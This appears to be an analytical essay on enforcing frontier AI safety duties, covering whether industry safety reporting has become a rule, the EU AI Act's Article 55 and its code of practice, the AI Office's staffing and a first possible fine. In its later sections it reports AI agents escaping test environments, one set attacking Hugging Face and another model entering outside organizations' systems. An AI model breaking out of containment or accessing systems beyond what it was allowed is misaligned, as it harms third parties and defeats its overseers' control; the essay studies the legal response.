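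The internet is probably the best argument for letting practice come first. Its engineers publish a specification as a proposal, companies try it, and it becomes a full Internet Standard only once independent versions work together and have been used successfully on a large scale. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance, and no government has to settle it.

But a fault in an internet protocol is easy to notice, because two computers fail to connect, and both owners want to fix it. A faulty safety test may go unnoticed for years, and a company whose model passes it has no reason to complain. Consensus should therefore work well for conventions, such as a common format for incident reports or a shared way of describing how a test was run. It is much less likely to settle how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to stop, because the companies would be voting on a limit that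 could delay their own releases.

The Oxford proposal seems better on that harder question, but this depends on which other institutions take responsibility for frontier AI. CAISI, the federal testing unit, cannot make developers follow its advice. The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch would have the expertise, but it would be judging its own founders.

### Whether this amounts to a rule

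Among the leading American companies, the duty to publish something about safety seems largely to meet Hart's two conditions. Their frameworks show the regular conduct, and people criticized departures from it several times in 2025. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without a model card, a document that reports safety tests, it answered its critics by calling the release experimental. A month later, OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 needed no separate safety report because it was not a frontier model. In July, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly condemned xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, and xAI published a model card in August.

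In their excuses, Google and OpenAI both accepted the rule and disputed what it covered, as the churchgoers did with babies in bonnets. Nobody at either company claimed that a frontier developer may release a finished model and say nothing about it.

Whether frontier developers share a common practice depends on which companies are counted. Of the twenty companies that signed at Seoul or later, twelve had published a framework ten months after the deadline, which is a majority but hardly a uniform practice. Of six leading American developers, all six would have. A California regulator can reasonably look at the smaller group, though a company outside it could fairly reply that it never shared the practice.

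Testing before release is also close to being a rule, at least for biological weapons and cyberattacks, but companies have not settled how much testing is enough. They set different thresholds and promise different responses, and METR doubts that even one of the more open companies has methods that would reveal a serious problem. Outside evaluation is at an earlier stage. Two companies have let evaluators in, on quite different terms, and OpenAI's critics are already holding it to Altman's promise. Their criticism is some sign that a standard is forming, but most of it comes from journalists, bloggers and the evaluators rather than competitors.

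Someone who thinks sanctions must wait until a practice is established could therefore already accept a fine for a leading developer that released a frontier model with no framework and no safety report. But they would have to object to a fine for a developer that tested for three days when a rival had tested for three weeks. The companies had not yet agreed even on when to assess internal models, which caused the most serious incident of 2026.

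## How the European Union enforces duties that are still being defined

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, before developers had settled such questions. The Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk," roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

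Article 55 requires a developer to evaluate its model with methods that reflect the state of the art, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware adequately secure. It does not specify a test, a deadline or a passing score.

The Act left those details to a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter is only for developers whose models carry systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* puts their number at 5 to 15 companies worldwide. The code is meant to serve until Europe's standards bodies finish formal standards.

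### Who wrote the code, and what signing it changes

Nine independent experts drafted the safety chapter over nine months. The chairs were Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, both AI researchers, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The six vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung, who had proposed penalties for frontier developers in 2023, and Marta Ziosi, who later worked on the Carnegie Endowment's report about SB 53. Nearly 1,000 participants took part in the wider process (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), and companies could comment on three drafts.

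OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code, while xAI signed only its safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code could hold back AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). Meta did have its own safety framework, with all nine elements that METR looked for.

Signing the code mainly gives a company a known yardstick for compliance, and the Commission must take the company's commitments into account when it sets a fine. The Act reserves its "presumption of conformity" for formal standards, although AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) says that companies following the code gain it. The code, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), warns that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance." A company that does not sign must show that it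 meets the same duties by other adequate means, which the Future of Life Institute thinks may take more time and effort.

If the developer that released a model without outside testing had signed the code, it would have had to bring in qualified independent evaluators or explain which of the code's exceptions applied. If it had not signed, it would have had to show some other adequate way of checking its own results. Either way, the Commission would charge it with breaching Article 55 of the Act, because the code is not law.

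The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. Mätzler calls the AI Office's approach during the year without fines "very cooperative." The Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists during that year, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. The panel had only "recently" held its first meeting when the year ended, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), so it can have done little monitoring for most of that time.

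### "State of the art"

The code's glossary defines best practice as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available at the time. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. A duty to follow the state of the art can therefore bind all developers before any of them accepts it, whereas a duty to follow best practice would depend on what they accept, much as Hart's social rules do.

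In a 1978 ruling on a nuclear reactor at Kalkar, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court distinguished the "generally accepted rules" of engineering from the state of the art. The court explained that officials can establish the generally accepted rules by finding out what most practitioners think. A duty to follow the state of the art covers the latest technical developments even if they are not yet generally accepted, so officials have to take a side when engineers disagree.

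The phrase recurs throughout the safety chapter. A signatory's safety framework, tests, models of how harm could occur and estimates of its likelihood must all be state-of-the-art. The chapter's introduction allows a less advanced method if it can "conclusively" rule out the risk. It also says that a different method deserves recognition if a developer can show that it is at least as safe and more efficient. The standard can also rise after a model's release. If better testing methods cast serious doubt on the developer's reasons for calling the model acceptable, the developer must update its report to the AI Office.

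Suppose a developer asks a new model 200 exam questions to check whether it could help a novice make a pathogen. Six months earlier, researchers had published a more thorough method, in which testers train a copy of the model to stop refusing and give it search tools. One of the developer's five rivals uses this method. An official could argue that the method was public, affordable and known to find abilities that exam questions miss, and that the exam could not conclusively rule out the danger. The rival's use of the method would help show that it is practical. The other four rivals would not have a defense merely because they are the majority.

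The developer might reply that specialists dispute the new method, or that six months was too short to adopt it. Both answers are reasonable, and a court would need expert witnesses to judge them.

A test of the actual model would strengthen the official's case. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials demand as much access as a developer's own employees have, including to the model's weights, and make the company switch off logging that would reveal what they are testing. If officials used the published method and the model gave working instructions that the developer had reported it could not give, the dispute would be about the accuracy of that report as well as the method.

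Finding independent experts to run such a test may be difficult, because the people who know the newest methods have often learned them by working with AI companies. The Commission can directly appoint members of its scientific panel, whose 60 members include Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research. But the regulation requires the Commission to consider any contracts an expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months, and Apollo has been working inside OpenAI.

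A precedent from data protection suggests that early cases will be simpler. European privacy law also requires security measures that take account of the state of the art. In 2020 Britain's regulator fined British Airways £20 million under that law, after attackers accessed the data of more than 400,000 people. Some of the missing protections were available in software the airline already used, so the regulator did not need to determine how far security research had advanced.

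However, a developer can follow the state of the art and still miss a danger, as METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods suggest, and the Commission cannot reasonably fine it for failing to use a method that nobody has invented.

### Borrowing from other industries

Measure 8.1 of the code, on who is responsible for risk, depends much less on new science. It divides responsibility into four parts and describes an arrangement that counts as fulfilling the measure, as long as it is appropriate to the risks:

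| Responsibility | What it involves | Who should hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Watching over how the company handles risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives who run the risky work, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | Assessing risks and checking how the company manages them | An executive who does not run research or products |
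| Assurance | Telling the board whether all this is adequate | A chief auditor or similar, supported by internal auditors and, where appropriate, outsiders |

A developer can divide the work differently, but it then loses the benefit of that presumption. Smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement.

This table resembles the "three lines of defense" that many banks use to manage risk: the managers who take the risks, a separate risk department that checks on them, and auditors who check on both. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, makes explicit that the table borrows from this model. It interprets the measure through its wording, the surrounding law and its purpose, and notes how the measure reflects best practice in other safety-critical industries. It then turns the results into priorities and a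 detailed checklist for developers.

These ways of reading can lead to different answers. A developer might appoint a chief risk officer who runs no products, but let the head of research set her pay. This might satisfy the wording. An official who looked at the purpose would object that she cannot freely check on the person who decides her salary. The official could also draw on an established practice from outside AI, since well-run banks give their risk officers direct access to the board.

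This resembles the nuclear utilities' use of navy methods, and it makes a breach fairly easy to prove, because an inspector can read an organization chart, a contract and the minutes of a committee. But a company with a perfect chart can still have poor safety. In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that the three lines had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Anthropic's eleven-month gap in its filters could have happened under the same arrangement.

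The report also came at an awkward time for developers, almost three months after the Commission gained the power to fine them. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here." A developer that had set up its committees in good faith that summer could fairly ask for time to adjust them.

### Fair warning or a captured rule-maker

Defenders of the code can say that it gives far better notice than Wyndham had from a general statute and a security guide. For example, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning that the model was involved. Every signatory must also assess four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and weapons such as biological or nuclear ones.

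Some of this went beyond existing practice. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, praised the safety chapter for setting a minimum standard that goes "far beyond current industry practices." *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticized provisions that went beyond the Act or did not fit "ecosystem readiness," which roughly means the field's current ability to carry them out.

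The gap between the code and industry practice was smaller than either description suggests. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's third draft with what leading companies had already promised or done. For most of the safety measures, it found something relevant in the documents of at least five companies. This does not mean that five companies complied, since a sentence in a company's framework may match only part of a measure. Several companies were doing part of what the code requires, but probably none was doing all of it.

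OpenAI and Anthropic accepted a duty to address loss of control before doing so was established practice. Both had signed the EU's code of practice by August 2025, but that December METR did not list loss of control as covered in either company's published policy, though companies may keep a separate framework for Europe. Because they signed, they can hardly claim that the duty surprised them.

Meta has more reason to object that a voluntary text is becoming law. The Act allows companies to comply by other means, but according to Mätzler, the AI Office expects companies that do not sign to comply with the code's chapters "another way." If so, officials are judging Meta by a document that unelected experts wrote and Meta refused to sign. However, elected lawmakers provided for such a code in the Act, and judges will have the last word on what Article 55 means. This is a good legal answer,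 but most companies would rather adopt the code than pay for a test case.

Other critics think companies had too much influence over the code. Two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that developers had better access to the drafters than civil society groups did. The code also leaves the most important decision to the companies. AI Frontiers points out that each developer defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, so two signatories could tolerate very different risks.

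Firm B, which promised as little as it could under SB 53, would find the European code harder to satisfy. It would have to define measurable risk levels, justify them, and add a margin for error. The AI Office could reject a weak justification even if the firm had kept every promise. To do that, however, officials would need their own view of how much risk is acceptable, and nobody has published a detailed one.

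### Forty officials and a large fine

The maximum fine is 3% of yearly revenue. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and a breach seems likely on first inspection.

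The AI Office has a small staff for its powers. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters of the safety chapter had asked for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They also wanted higher pay and faster hiring, since the Commission competes for experts with the companies it regulates.

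The AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. The Commission did not name the recipients. It sent no request to some developers because it had already been in close contact with them.

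By October, the AI Office had asked OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that got into three outside organizations' systems that summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office thought the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One of its questions was whether the companies ran their models in environments that the models could not break out of. It is unclear whether these questions were part of the August requests, because *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the questions to October.

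### Models that escape from a test

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that this exemption plainly covers the two incidents. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when it escapes from a test.

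An unnamed official told the same outlet that the Commission will not police testing as such, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission compared such an escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

The comparison explains why Europeans would want a rule, but it does not show that the Act contains one. Whether the Act applies depends on what the company did with the model, and OpenAI did not offer its escaped agents to anyone. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions," but this does little to help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape hardly fits that definition.

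A better argument would start from the duty to assess risk. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. According to the Act's preamble, developers should manage systemic risk throughout a model's life. By signing the code, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted that this includes development before a model reaches the market, which makes it awkward for them to call the idea absurd. But a voluntary code cannot widen a statute, and a judge could decide that the companies had agreed to more than the law requires.

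Lawyers who doubt the Commission's power assume that neither company had yet placed its model on the EU market. But according to Stan's July report, one of the two models that escaped was Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If a version of an escaped model was already on sale in Europe, its developer could not so easily rely on an exemption for work done before release.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission might open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission had not yet accused either company of a breach or fined any developer under these rules.

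### What a first fine would have to prove

To fine a developer under Article 55, the Commission would first have to show that the developer had a model with systemic risk on the EU market and that the research exemption did not cover its conduct. It would then have to identify what Article 55 required at the time. For the Hugging Face attack, it might argue that a careful developer would have run such experiments on computers with no route to the internet. It would need evidence that this was feasible and that specialists already knew of the danger. It would help that METR had described agents breaking out of closed test environments in June.

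The Commission must also prove that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. It would not have to prove that anyone was hurt, which makes the European duty much broader than the incident reporting in SB 53.

The timing could make it hard to fine OpenAI. The duties were in force when its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the power to fine began on 2 August. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offense. The Court of Justice has applied the ban on retroactive penalties to fines on companies in competition cases, so it would probably do so here. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that poor containment continued into August or later.

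The developer would then have at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It could also see the documents the Commission relied on. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a new request for information, restarts this period, up to a total of ten years. The developer could appeal to the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

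Fining a developer for a bad answer to a request for information would be much simpler. Refusing to answer is grounds for a fine on its own, as Stan notes, and so is sending incorrect or misleading information. The Commission would have to compare what the company wrote with what it knew, without defining the state of the art or deciding whether the Act covers an escaped model's test. Because OpenAI and Anthropic sent their replies after the power to fine began, those replies could expose either company to a penalty even if the July attack never does.
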